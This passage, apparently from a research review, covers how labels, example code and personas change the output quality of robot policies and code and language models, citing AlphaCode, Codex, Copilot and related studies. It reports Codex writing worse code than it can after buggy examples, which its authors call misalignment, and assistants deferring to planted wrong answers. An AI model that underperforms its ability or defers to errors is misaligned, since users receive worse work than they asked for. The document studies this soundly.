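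π*0.6 set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstrations counted as positive in pre-training, and about 40% of the robot's own attempts in later rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, where training on demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow robot, it lowered the share to 10%. But each new threshold requires another training run, and a strict threshold leaves few positive examples to learn from. *ROVE* (2026), a later method for humanoid robots, both labels the top 30% of actions as positive and adds guidance at run time.

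### Throughput, success and further rounds

The main tests covered four tasks with time limits: folding a T-shirt or a pair of shorts (200 seconds), folding a button-up shirt (500 seconds), making a double espresso (200 seconds), and building, labelling and stacking a box (600 seconds). Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput (successful completions per hour). They compared the final model with π0.6, an earlier model that learned by plain imitation, and with their own model before and after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

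The final model did best on every task. Compared with the version fine-tuned on demonstrations, it more than doubled throughput on button-up shirts and espresso, and roughly halved failures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on everything except button-up shirts. On T-shirts and shorts, the fine-tuned version already succeeded nearly every time, so most of the gain was in speed. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

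Amin and colleagues tracked two of the tasks over two rounds of data collection:

| Task | New data in each round | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without human help | Success rate above 90% | Throughput 50% higher than at the start |
| Boxes | 600 attempts without help, 360 with corrections | Higher success rate, lower throughput | Higher success rate again, throughput doubled |

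The laundry result shows that the method can work without human corrections, but the evidence from another test is less clear. The robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier model often got it wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without any corrections, but the appendix lists more than 600 correction episodes for the same experiment.

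### How much of the gain comes from the label

Every round adds data as well as new labels, so these results don't isolate the effect of conditioning. The closest comparison in the paper is with two other methods trained on the final model's laundry data. One imitated high-advantage actions more heavily than the rest, and the other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. However, both started from a model pre-trained without advantage labels, which may account for some of the difference. Amin and colleagues don't report how well plain imitation of the same data works, or how the final model behaves when the label is set to negative.

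*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a reproduction of RECAP's labelling on a fixed dataset, with a different robot and an older base model. The tasks were pouring water and folding a towel, and in half of the trials a person disturbed the robot once.

| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35% | 20% |
| RECAP, smaller data budget (N = 50) | 55% | 30% |
| RECAP, double the budget (N = 100) | 75% | 60% |
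| RePO-VLA, double the budget | 70% | 65% |

Each figure averages only 20 trials, so the five-point gaps between the last two rows amount to one trial each. The comparison leaves out RECAP's repeated rounds. The two methods also used different data. RECAP learned from the base model's own attempts, while Liufu and colleagues deliberately caused failures and recorded the recoveries. They conclude that neither method dominates. The gain over the base model combines the effects of the labels and the added data, and doubling the data alone made a large difference.

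Two other experiments in the same paper better isolate the label's effect, although the label measures progress towards success instead of advantage. In the first, Liufu and colleagues trained two models on the same towel-folding data, one with labels and one without. The labelled model succeeded in 70% of trials and the unlabelled one in 20%. Imitating only successful demonstrations had produced a 40% success rate, so the failures in the data hurt performance when no labels separated them from the successes.

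In the second, they changed only the value that the user requested from a trained model. The robot succeeded in 22 of 30 trials when asked for the highest value, and in 14 of 30 when asked for zero. Even allowing for chance in so few trials, the robot was far from incompetent when asked for bad actions.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran similar comparisons with demonstrations that included deliberate mistakes and retries. Its method trains a classifier to label actions directly and feeds the label into every layer of the part of the network that generates movements.

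| Task | Trials per model | Same data, no labels | Same data, ALIGN's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking bowls | 30 | 50% | 90% |
| Hanging a key | 30 | 3% | 57% |
| Opening a wardrobe | 50 | 34% | 86% |

With a label like RECAP's, a thresholded score written into the prompt, the policy succeeded 50% of the time on the bowls and 27% on the key. Conditioning made no difference in one task and a substantial difference in the other. These results may understate what RECAP can do, because Wang and colleagues labelled the top 70% of actions as positive, whereas Amin and colleagues' appendix gives a much stricter 10% to 40%.

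As with the Decision Transformer, filtering the data achieved much of the gain that labelling did. On the wardrobe task, Wang and colleagues deleted the 5.7% of the data that their classifier labelled as bad and imitated the rest, which raised success from 34% to 76%. Keeping the bad actions and labelling them instead added another ten percentage points.

A network can also respond only weakly to its label. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), Zhou and Levine, who also co-wrote the RECAP paper, trained policies on numerical advantages in 20 simulated tasks. Changing the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile affected the chosen action less than half as much as changing the random noise did. They attribute this partly to the data, which usually contain only one action for each situation and so give little direct evidence of how the action should vary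 with the label. The policies responded much better to the label once they added alternative actions, sampled from an unconditioned model and labelled with their estimated advantages.

### What repeated rounds add

One round of conditioning selects among actions already in the data. An action that nobody took has β(a|o) = 0 in the formula, so raising the weight or making the threshold stricter can't make the policy choose it. The policy can still outperform every recorded episode by choosing well at each step, as in the two-leg example, but it can't do better than the best recorded action in each situation.

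Repeating the selection doesn't raise this ceiling unless something new enters the data. In the grasping example, suppose the improved policy's attempts replaced the old recordings and each kind of grasp kept its chance of a positive label. Careful grasps would make up 43% of the data, and conditioning again would raise their share to 69%. A guidance weight of 2 would produce the same 69% share in one round.

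A real second round also introduces new actions, through randomness in the policy and corrections by people, and the robot reaches new situations. Amin and colleagues retrained the value function and reset the threshold each time. As the robot's usual performance improves, an action has to be better to earn a positive label, so the same request represents a higher standard.

How far this can go depends on how varied the new attempts are. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP has no systematic way of exploring and relies on the policy's randomness and on human help. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) studied the problem in simulation with a different reinforcement learning method. As training went on, the robot's attempts became more alike and its success rate levelled off early. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked as well as training on all of them, and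 much better than training on 512 ordinary ones.

Kong and colleagues then used conditioning to collect more varied data. They grouped human demonstrations by style of movement, labeled each group, and picked labels at random during data collection. On four real tasks, with only 20 attempts per task in each round, a version of this method had an average success rate about six percentage points higher than that of a similar multi-round method without the style labels.

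## AlphaCode: labelling solutions as correct or incorrect

A program is easier to grade than a robot's grasp, because running it on test cases shows whether it works. DeepMind used such grades to train AlphaCode, a system for entering programming competitions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reports that the system ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants in simulated contests, making it the first computer system to compete with human entrants. Current models are far stronger, but AlphaCode is relevant here because DeepMind trained it on solutions labelled as correct or incorrect, and then tested what happened when it asked the model for an incorrect one.

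### A header above every problem

In a programming competition, a contestant reads a problem several paragraphs long, writes a program and submits it to a server, which runs it on hidden tests. The program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Li and colleagues collected 13,328 problems for training, with hundreds of human submissions for each. Of these submissions, 27% of those in C++ and 47% of those in Python were correct.

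Li and colleagues first trained a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code. They then fine-tuned it to reproduce each submission, given the problem and a short header. The header listed the problem's difficulty rating, tags for the kind of algorithm it might need (such as "greedy" or "binary search"), the programming language, and the words "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". At run time, they always asked for a correct solution.

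AlphaCode generated up to a million programs for each new problem, with random tags and ratings for variety. It discarded those that failed the example tests printed in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest. Li and colleagues measured this with two scores:

- *pass@k* is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k generated programs is correct.
- *10@k* is the percentage solved when the system generates k programs but may submit only ten, which it has to choose without seeing the hidden tests.

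A high pass@k only requires the model to write a correct program among its attempts, while a high 10@k also requires the system to pick that program out.

### What the label changed

Li and colleagues added AlphaCode's features one at a time to a model with about a billion parameters, and tested each version on 117 new problems. Adding the correctness label had this effect on 10@k:

| Programs generated per problem | Before adding the label | After adding the label |
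|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

Each problem counts for 0.85 percentage points, so the gain shrinks from about four problems to about one. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in the last two rows. Interpolation between the rows suggests that the label helped as much as generating 3.5 times as many programs at the 1,000 level, and about twice as many at the 100,000 level.

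Some of this gain may not come from the label. When Li and colleagues added the label, they also added a second training task, in which a small extra network predicted from the model's internal state whether a submission was correct. They also do not make clear whether the earlier version was trained on incorrect submissions at all. The table compares two differently trained models rather than two requests to the same model.

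In an appendix experiment, Li and colleagues changed only the label given to a trained model. Asking for an incorrect solution lowered 10@k but not pass@k. Removing the label lowered both scores, though not significantly.

A made-up case shows how one score can fall while the other stays the same. Suppose the model writes 10,000 programs for a problem and five of them are correct. If 40 programs pass the example tests, ten random picks from those 40 include a correct one 78% of the time. If 100 pass, still with only five correct, the chance drops to 42%. The problem counts as solved under pass@k either way. Li and colleagues interpret their result similarly, suggesting that the "incorrect" label may have produced more programs that passed the example tests and then failed the hidden ones. So when asked for a failure, AlphaCode seems to have produced near misses rather than the work of someone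 who can't program. However, pass@k wouldn't change if the number of correct programs for a problem fell from 50 to five.

### The rating is not a skill label

Codeforces, the site that hosts the contests, rates both people and problems, and Li and colleagues estimated AlphaCode's rating as a contestant at 1238. But the rating in the header, between 800 and 3500, is the problem's difficulty, not the author's skill. Lower ratings in the header generally worked better than higher ones, and a random rating did about as well as any fixed rating. High ratings hurt most on easy problems and did relatively better on hard ones.

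Strong programmers presumably wrote most of the correct solutions to hard problems, so a high difficulty rating is also weak evidence of a skilled author. However, conditioning on a high rating did not improve AlphaCode's programming. Li and colleagues add that low ratings might encourage simple programs that run too slowly.

### Why the label had so little effect

A model that imitated human contestants perfectly would write only correct programs when asked for correct solutions, because whether a program is correct depends only on the program and the problem. Even without a label, it would succeed about as often as the contestants. Fewer than 1% of AlphaCode's programs passed even the example tests, so it fell short mainly because it imitated the contestants poorly, and no label could make up for that.

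Part of the difficulty is that correct and incorrect submissions look alike, since a single wrong character can break a program. Li and colleagues had removed the worst submissions from the data, including those that passed less than 10% of the tests, so many of the remaining failures probably came from people who had understood much of the problem. A model that learned what "incorrect" meant from such examples would produce nearly correct programs, which fits the appendix result.

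The filtering after sampling explains some of the rest. It already removes more than 99% of the programs, so a label that only prevented obvious failures would save computing time but lead to few additional solved problems. This fits the shrinking gain in the table. Filtering can't explain why the "incorrect" label left pass@k unchanged, because pass@k involves no filtering. The large number of attempts may have hidden a change in quality in that case.

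The best-supported explanation is that the label "correct" doesn't specify which algorithm to use. Li and colleagues rewrote five problems to make the algorithm explicit. One had presented a simple calculation through a story about a schoolgirl learning about binary numbers. Without the story, the share of correct programs rose from 12% to 56%. On another problem it rose from under 1% to 85%. It at least tripled on all five, so the model could often write the program when the statement made clear what to compute.

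Tags carry a little of this information. For a problem with a neat solution from number theory, AlphaCode found 29 correct programs when given the tag "number theory" and 9 when given "brute force".

AlphaCode may also have had little to learn from the failed submissions. In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared return labels with training on only the best examples. They argue that labels should work better only if the discarded examples contain useful information that the model doesn't already have. AlphaCode had already learned to program from public code, and in an early version, adding more problems helped more than adding more solutions to the same problems.

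### Quality labels in pretraining

Labels have much stronger effects on qualities that are visible in the text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch, with a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code. When the markers tracked offensive language, text generated with the "good" marker had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without markers. The label did not fully control the output, and scores kept rising over ten rounds of an automated search for prompts that provoked offensive replies.

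For Python code, the markers recorded whether each line followed the language's official style guide. The labelled model did worse than an ordinarily trained one on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Only a model trained on filtered data matched the ordinary model, and only on pass@100. Code can follow the style guide and still be incorrect, so asking for well-styled code needn't produce correct code.

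Later work labelled whole documents for general quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with a quality score from 0 to 5 before most documents. The labelled model averaged 46.6% over nine tests when given no label and 47.0% when asked for "Quality Score: 5". A model trained without labels averaged 46.7%. There was little low-quality text to exclude by asking for a high score, because the dataset contained only documents that scored 3 or higher.

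Those results came from prompts with five worked examples. Without examples, the labelled model fell to 45.8% when its label was left empty, while the ordinary model stayed at 46.7%. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a likely reason in experiments on artificial languages. Training with labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. Explicit labels can therefore weaken a model's response to skill that the prompt only implies.

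The finer scores in *Beyond URLs* raised the average to 47.3%, but the label was left empty for that result, so the gain did not come from prompting the model for high quality.

It is also uncertain what a quality score measures. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) examined classifiers trained to tell a small, high-quality collection from ordinary web text. It concluded that their scores reflect similarity to that collection in style or subject matter more than general quality. A model asked for a high score may then just write more like that collection.

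### Asking for a source

A document's source can be a more informative label than a coarse score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a model of 1.6 billion parameters trained with web domains on 160 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 240 billion. The same paper tested what happened when the user named a source at run time, in prompts without worked examples:

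| Test | No source | 4chan, a message board | Fact Monster, a trivia site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

Each test had 1,000 questions, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. The trivia site raised accuracy by up to six points, perhaps partly because its pages look like quizzes. The message board lowered it by at most three points, so the model still scored far above guessing. When the prompts contained five worked examples, a suitable source for each test added only half a point on average.

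### The largest gains

Cui, Lu and colleagues at NVIDIA report much larger effects in *Introspective X Training* (2026). They had a language model grade documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency. They converted each document's overall grade into one of five labels, from "low" to "high", and put that label at the start of the document. They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code, which made up about 15% of the data.

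| Test | Ordinary training | Training with quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| HumanEval | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Average of eight tests | 43.1% | 48.7% |

In a related experiment, Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematics or code, using documents labelled for quality. Without a label at run time, this model performed about as well as one with ordinary training, so nearly all of the benefit came from supplying the label at run time. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a quality label raising effective competence. Unlike AlphaCode's correctness label, this label graded the explanation and expertise in a document, which are easier to see in the text than a hidden bug.

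The gains were smaller when the data varied less in quality. When models were fine-tuned on curated question-and-answer data, labels raised the average scores on three datasets by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. Results were mixed for a larger model already trained on 18 trillion tokens. Adding labels to its further training on code raised its HumanEval score by 10.3 points but lowered its score on MBPP, another set of programming tasks, by 4.7 points.

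Cui and colleagues also replaced the labels with written critiques, such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise." For a fair comparison, they gave the ordinary model the same prefixes. It scored 39.6% on MATH with the five labels to choose from and 48.7% with about two dozen critiques, although its training data had no critiques attached. Part of that rise may come from having more prefixes to choose from, but the result suggests that a description of good work can raise a model's performance without any labelled training.

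## Codex: buggy code in the prompt and the code that follows

Bad work in a prompt can lower a model's performance in much the same way, even without labels in the prompt or the training data. The best-known evidence comes from Codex, which OpenAI trained on Python code from GitHub. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2021, found that it wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones. They concluded that it was capable of better code than it was writing. Their prompts did not state the author's skill, so the model could only infer it from the code.

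### Three buggy functions, then a new problem

The experiment used 158 problems from HumanEval. Each consists of the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a comment describing what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and automatic tests check the result. For 30 of the problems, Chen and colleagues also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. The bugs were ordinary mistakes, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, and the code often ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. One function should list the planets between two others, but works only if the user names the one nearer the Sun first. Another should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence together.

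Most prompts opened with three solved problems, drawn at random from those 30, excluding the problem under test. The three solutions were either all correct or all buggy. Some prompts also had a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs", and others had no examples. The sampling temperature was low, at 0.2.

Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap widened as the models got larger. Instructing Codex to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

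The direction of these results matches the earlier bug-rate calculation for a mixture of experts and novices. Their size is harder to explain, because a low temperature should hide most differences in carelessness. If a function depends on a single token that novices get right 70% of the time, a temperature of 0.2 reduces the error rate of a model imitating them from 30% to 1.4%, because it raises each probability to the fifth power before rescaling. Buggy examples can therefore lower the score much at this temperature only if they change which continuation is most likely on at least some problems. This is plausible for Codex, which solved only 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, so right and wrong continuations probably had similar probabilities on many problems.

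Chen and colleagues took the growing gap as a warning that the problem would persist or get worse in larger models. A larger model may be better at detecting subtle bugs, and a model that can't distinguish buggy examples from correct ones has no basis for responding differently to them. But the gap would also widen if buggy examples reduced every model's score by the same proportion. If they reduced it by a third, a model that solves 12% of the problems would lose four percentage points, and one that solves 30% would lose ten.

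The weak effect of the instruction is less surprising. Codex had learned to continue files rather than follow requests, and in a file the instruction is just another comment. A comment that mentions bugs in the code above may even be evidence that the file is buggy.

### What Codex could have done

Chen and colleagues used their broad definition of capability to show that Codex wrote worse code than it could. The definition covers anything a model can do with prompting or light fine-tuning, as well as any ability it must be using to succeed at some other task. For instance, a model that reliably repairs faulty functions must be able to recognise at least some faults.

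The evidence of capability in this experiment is that Codex solved more problems when the prompt included correct examples, even though those examples did not contain the answer to the problem being tested. Fine-tuning provides similar evidence. After further training on correct, self-contained functions, the largest model solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, up from 28.8%, though part of that gain may come from practice with the format.

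Chen and colleagues called this result *misalignment*. They define a model as misaligned if it gives a worse answer than it is capable of and is also capable of telling when the user wants the better one. They did not test the second condition, but assumed that fine-tuning could easily teach Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. Even if that assumption is wrong, Codex still wrote worse code than it was capable of writing.

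They also considered whether Codex might have been unable to write good code after the buggy prompts simply because those prompts were unlike anything in its training data. They thought this unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bugs. That reasoning is reasonable for individual bugs, but a file in which three functions in a row don't do what their docstrings describe must be much rarer than a file with a bug. The experiment included no prompts with odd but correct code, which would have helped settle the question.

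### When the bug is in the unfinished function

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, reported a far larger drop, but in a different kind of test. They put the bug in the very function that the model had to finish. To build a dataset called buggy-HumanEval, they took correct solutions, reversed one operator (turning + into −, for example) and kept the altered programs that failed a test. They then cut each program off after the altered line, which gave them 1,896 unfinished functions. The table shows how often one attempt produced a program that passed every test:

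| What the model received | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | CodeGen, 2 billion | InCoder, 1 billion | InCoder, 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opening | 43.0% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| Buggy opening | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| No opening | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Buggy opening, with the most suspicious line rewritten first | 14.1% | 24.9% | 9.1% | 16.4% |

The buggy opening stays in the finished program, so even an excellent programmer may not be able to make it work by only adding lines at the end. In one example, a function should report whether a bank balance ever drops below zero, but the altered line subtracts each transaction instead of adding it. The remaining code could still return the right answer by checking whether the reversed balance ever rises above zero, but few programmers would write that, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to write it either.

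Dinh and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model should at worst ignore a buggy opening, but all four models scored lower with one than with no opening. The larger CodeGen model scored about 52 points lower with a buggy opening than with a correct one, but only about 6 points lower than with no opening. Most of the 52-point difference comes from the help that a correct opening gives. When the system could rewrite a single line before continuing, scores rose well above those with no opening. The main obstacle was therefore having to keep the buggy line, and the experiment gives little evidence that the models were imitating a worse programmer.

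Real mistakes had a similar effect. Dinh and colleagues used rejected and accepted submissions by the same contestants and found success rates of 24.1% to 37.8% after correct openings, compared with 1.2% to 4.3% after buggy ones.

### A careless author, a copied pattern or a confusing prompt

The Codex result has three plausible explanations. First, the model may infer that the code's author is careless and predict more mistakes of every kind. Second, it may copy particular patterns from the prompt, including the faulty ones. Third, unusual input may make its output worse, in which case odd but correct code should have a similar effect.

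Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested author inference by changing the name at the top of a file. They used GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that ran on a version of Codex, and had it write a function that removes an email address from a database. If such a function pastes the address straight into a database command, an attacker can enter a command in place of the address. This flaw is called SQL injection. Starting from one prompt, they made 16 separate changes, including these:

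| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Names Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library, as the file's author | 4 of 25 |
| Names Hammond Pearce, the study's lead author | 11 of 24 |
| Misspells words throughout the file | 13 of 23 |
| Removes the comment describing the function | 13 of 25 |
| Rewords that comment without changing its meaning | 10 of 25 |
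| Adds "in a secure manner" to the comment | 10 of 25 |
| Reads the database login details from system settings instead of writing them in the code | 8 of 25 |
| Adds a safe database function above | 0 of 18 |
| Adds a vulnerable database function above | 17 of 18 |

Pearce and colleagues expected Petrov's name to help, since many people have presumably checked his widely used code for security flaws. The count fell by only two suggestions, which could easily be chance. The increase with Pearce's own name is also weak evidence of author inference, because rewording the comment had almost the same effect and a researcher who studies code security is an unlikely model for careless code. Misspellings did about as much harm as removing the comment, so they are not clear evidence that Codex inferred a careless author. The test is compatible with author inference but gives it little support.

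By contrast, the added functions had a clear effect. If Copilot infers what kind of author wrote the prompt, that could explain part of the effect, because someone who writes one safe database command will probably write others. But careful programmers also keep login details out of their code, and doing so in the prompt did not reduce the number of vulnerable suggestions. Copilot responded strongly only when the prompt contained the same kind of code that it had to write, which favours copying as the explanation.

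Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied how this sort of copying happens inside a network. They asked language models to classify short texts after seeing examples with false labels. They swapped the labels consistently within each prompt, so every sports story might be labeled "business". After 40 examples, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate with swapped labels than with correct ones. Its mistakes tended to follow the examples, since on tasks with more than two labels it chose the swapped label about twice as often as it had with no examples.

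The gap was still 15 points with random labels, which offered no consistent swap to copy, so copying may not explain the whole loss. Some of it could come from disruption, or from lacking the useful information in correct examples.

Halawi and colleagues also read off the model's provisional answer after each layer. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples until about the 13th layer, then diverged sharply. Switching off everything after the 16th layer raised accuracy with swapped labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct labels. They traced part of the effect to attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Certain heads in the later layers copied the labels from similar earlier examples. Removing five of these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average across 14 datasets.

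These interventions recovered better answers from the same network, so it had not lost the ability to produce them. However, a consistent swap can also look like a new definition of the labels, in which case following it would be sensible.

It is harder to explain the Codex result by copying, because the bugs in the prompt came from unrelated functions. A mistake in the order of the planets gives a model little to copy into a program about prime numbers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), with errors that were just as hard to copy. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with a fabricated history containing a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate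 the models were at the 100th turn.

The scoring counted only whether a model correctly updated the previous total, so an earlier error did not automatically make a later answer wrong. Accuracy at the 100th turn was below its starting level even with a perfect history, but it fell further when a history of the same length contained errors, so length alone can't explain the result. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will predict more errors after a record full of them. Another possibility is that a history that contradicts the dictionary makes it unclear which total the model should continue from.

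An example in *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) suggests that some errors mislead a model much more than others. GPT-4o had to adapt code to a new setting where a plus sign in the code was wrong. The plus sign looked consistent with the lines around it, and GPT-4o gave it a probability of 100%. When the researchers left the operator blank or replaced it with a minus sign, a more isolated error, the model chose the correct operator. If GPT-4o had been responding to general signs of a careless author, the minus sign should have misled it too.

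Copying best explains the largest effects, such as Copilot's response to a vulnerable function. The Codex and running-total results seem to need a broader explanation, but neither experiment shows whether the model inferred a careless author or was disrupted by contradictory input.

### Old bugs after sound code

Models can also reproduce a bug when the code above it contains no obvious mistake. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected 546 historical bugs from Java projects and gave seven models the code before each faulty line. On average, a model wrote 151 lines that matched or resembled the later fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug, while the rest resembled neither. Of GPT-4o's buggy lines, 152 (83%) were identical to the historical bug. Guo and colleagues interpret such exact matches as memorised training data. They compared the text of the lines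 without running the programs, so a correct line written in an unusual way could count as a failure.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested the memorisation explanation. They searched Stack-v2, a public collection of code used to train the models they tested, for both versions of 16,899 pairs of single-statement bugs and fixes. For 67% of the pairs, they found neither version. For these pairs, the models, which had up to 15 billion parameters, still reproduced the exact bug more often than the exact fix. The imbalance was greatest when only the bug had appeared in the collection, while seeing only the fix helped very little. Memorisation thus makes the problem worse but isn't its only cause.

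Both studies cover only places where a programmer made a mistake. A perfect imitator of that programmer would write the bug, even after good code. A high rate of bugs on these lines is therefore not evidence that the model inferred the author was a beginner, and it doesn't measure how often the model makes mistakes elsewhere.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also looked for signs that the models could distinguish the fix from the bug. When neither version was in the collection, the least likely token in the fix had a higher probability than the least likely token in the bug in 76% to 79% of pairs. They take this as evidence that the models have learned something about correctness that their output doesn't show. But the chance of generating a line depends on all its tokens. Perplexity, which accounts for every token and adjusts for length, favoured the fix in only 56% to 58% of pairs.

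### What post-trained models do

Codex was a base model, so current assistants, whose training rewards good answers, may not respond to buggy code the same way. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviews 126 studies and lists a model's ability to follow instructions, its size and its training data among the main influences on how many bugs it writes. A request to ignore earlier bugs might therefore work better now than it did with Codex.

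Post-trained models still perform worse when a conversation contains errors. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by putting a wrong answer into the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the assistant's earlier reply. It reports that performance fell by 38% on mathematics and 40% on programming problems. In experiments on smaller models, repeating the mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by at least another 14%.

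This differs from the Codex experiment because the wrong answer here was to the same question the model had to solve. The model could repeat it or defer to the user without inferring anything about the author's skill. The programming test also used only problems the model had already failed once, so the 40% figure is not an estimate for everyday programming.

Reasoning before answering seems to help a good deal. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes did not affect "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning first, while increasing model size alone did not prevent the problem. This protection may fail if the error is in the reasoning itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that the larger models it tested could identify irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but struggled to recover when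 the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning.

Coding agents, which read and edit whole projects, seem to cope well with messy code as long as it works. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) compared six pairs of projects. The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one had far more duplicated logic, dead code and similar faults. In one pair, an automatic checker found 94 problems in the clean version and 2,825 in the messy one. Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which makes the checker. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version and was not told which version it had.

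The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. If it had been matching the apparent skill of the earlier programmers, its pass rate should have been lower on messy code. Messy code did make the agent less efficient. On the clean versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

However, untidy code that works is weaker evidence of an incompetent author than code that fails. The tests also checked only what the agent's additions did, so the agent may have written messier code in the messier projects without lowering its score. Trivedi and Schmitt point to SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs as the requirements change. The programs became more verbose and less well structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as comparable code maintained by people. The agents may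 have been imitating their own earlier work, but small faults could also accumulate without imitation.

Post-trained models can still do worse work to match a bad context, most clearly when it contains a wrong answer to the question being asked. None of these newer studies repeats the Codex test, so it is unclear whether unrelated bugs have the same effect.

Further training can make a model more resistant to errors in its context. Nam and colleagues trained small models by reinforcement learning on conversations with planted mistakes, rewarding them for correct answers. When the context contained errors, these models did 43% to 60% better than models trained by the same method without the planted mistakes.

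## Expert personas: telling a language model that it is skilled

Codex had to infer an author's skill from example code, but a user can also state the skill directly, with a line such as "You are a senior software engineer". The character that such a line describes is called a *persona*. A persona is a form of implied skill, and it improves the work only if the model associates the claim with better work. Prompting guides have recommended expert personas for years, but there has never been much evidence that they make answers more correct.

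### The evidence that made personas popular

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) gives an early and influential example, in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading base model, translates French into English. The prompt gives the French phrase, followed by "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". A document that starts this way should continue with a good translation.

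They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the wording of a translation matches a human one. They compared their prompt with OpenAI's own format and with a bare layout, which consisted of the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon:

| Prompt | Smaller GPT-3 model | Larger GPT-3 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
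| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The prompt describing a masterful translator outperformed the prompt with ten worked examples on both models. But on the larger model, the colon prompt did just as well, although it contained no claim of skill.

Reynolds and McDonell's analysis suggests why. With OpenAI's format and no examples, GPT-3 often wrote another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of attempting a translation. They argued that a prompt should rule out the continuations the user doesn't want, and both of their prompts make anything except an English translation unlikely. Most of the improvement over OpenAI's format therefore probably came from making the task clear. They didn't try the translator sentence without "masterful" and "flawlessly", which would have isolated the effect of claiming skill.

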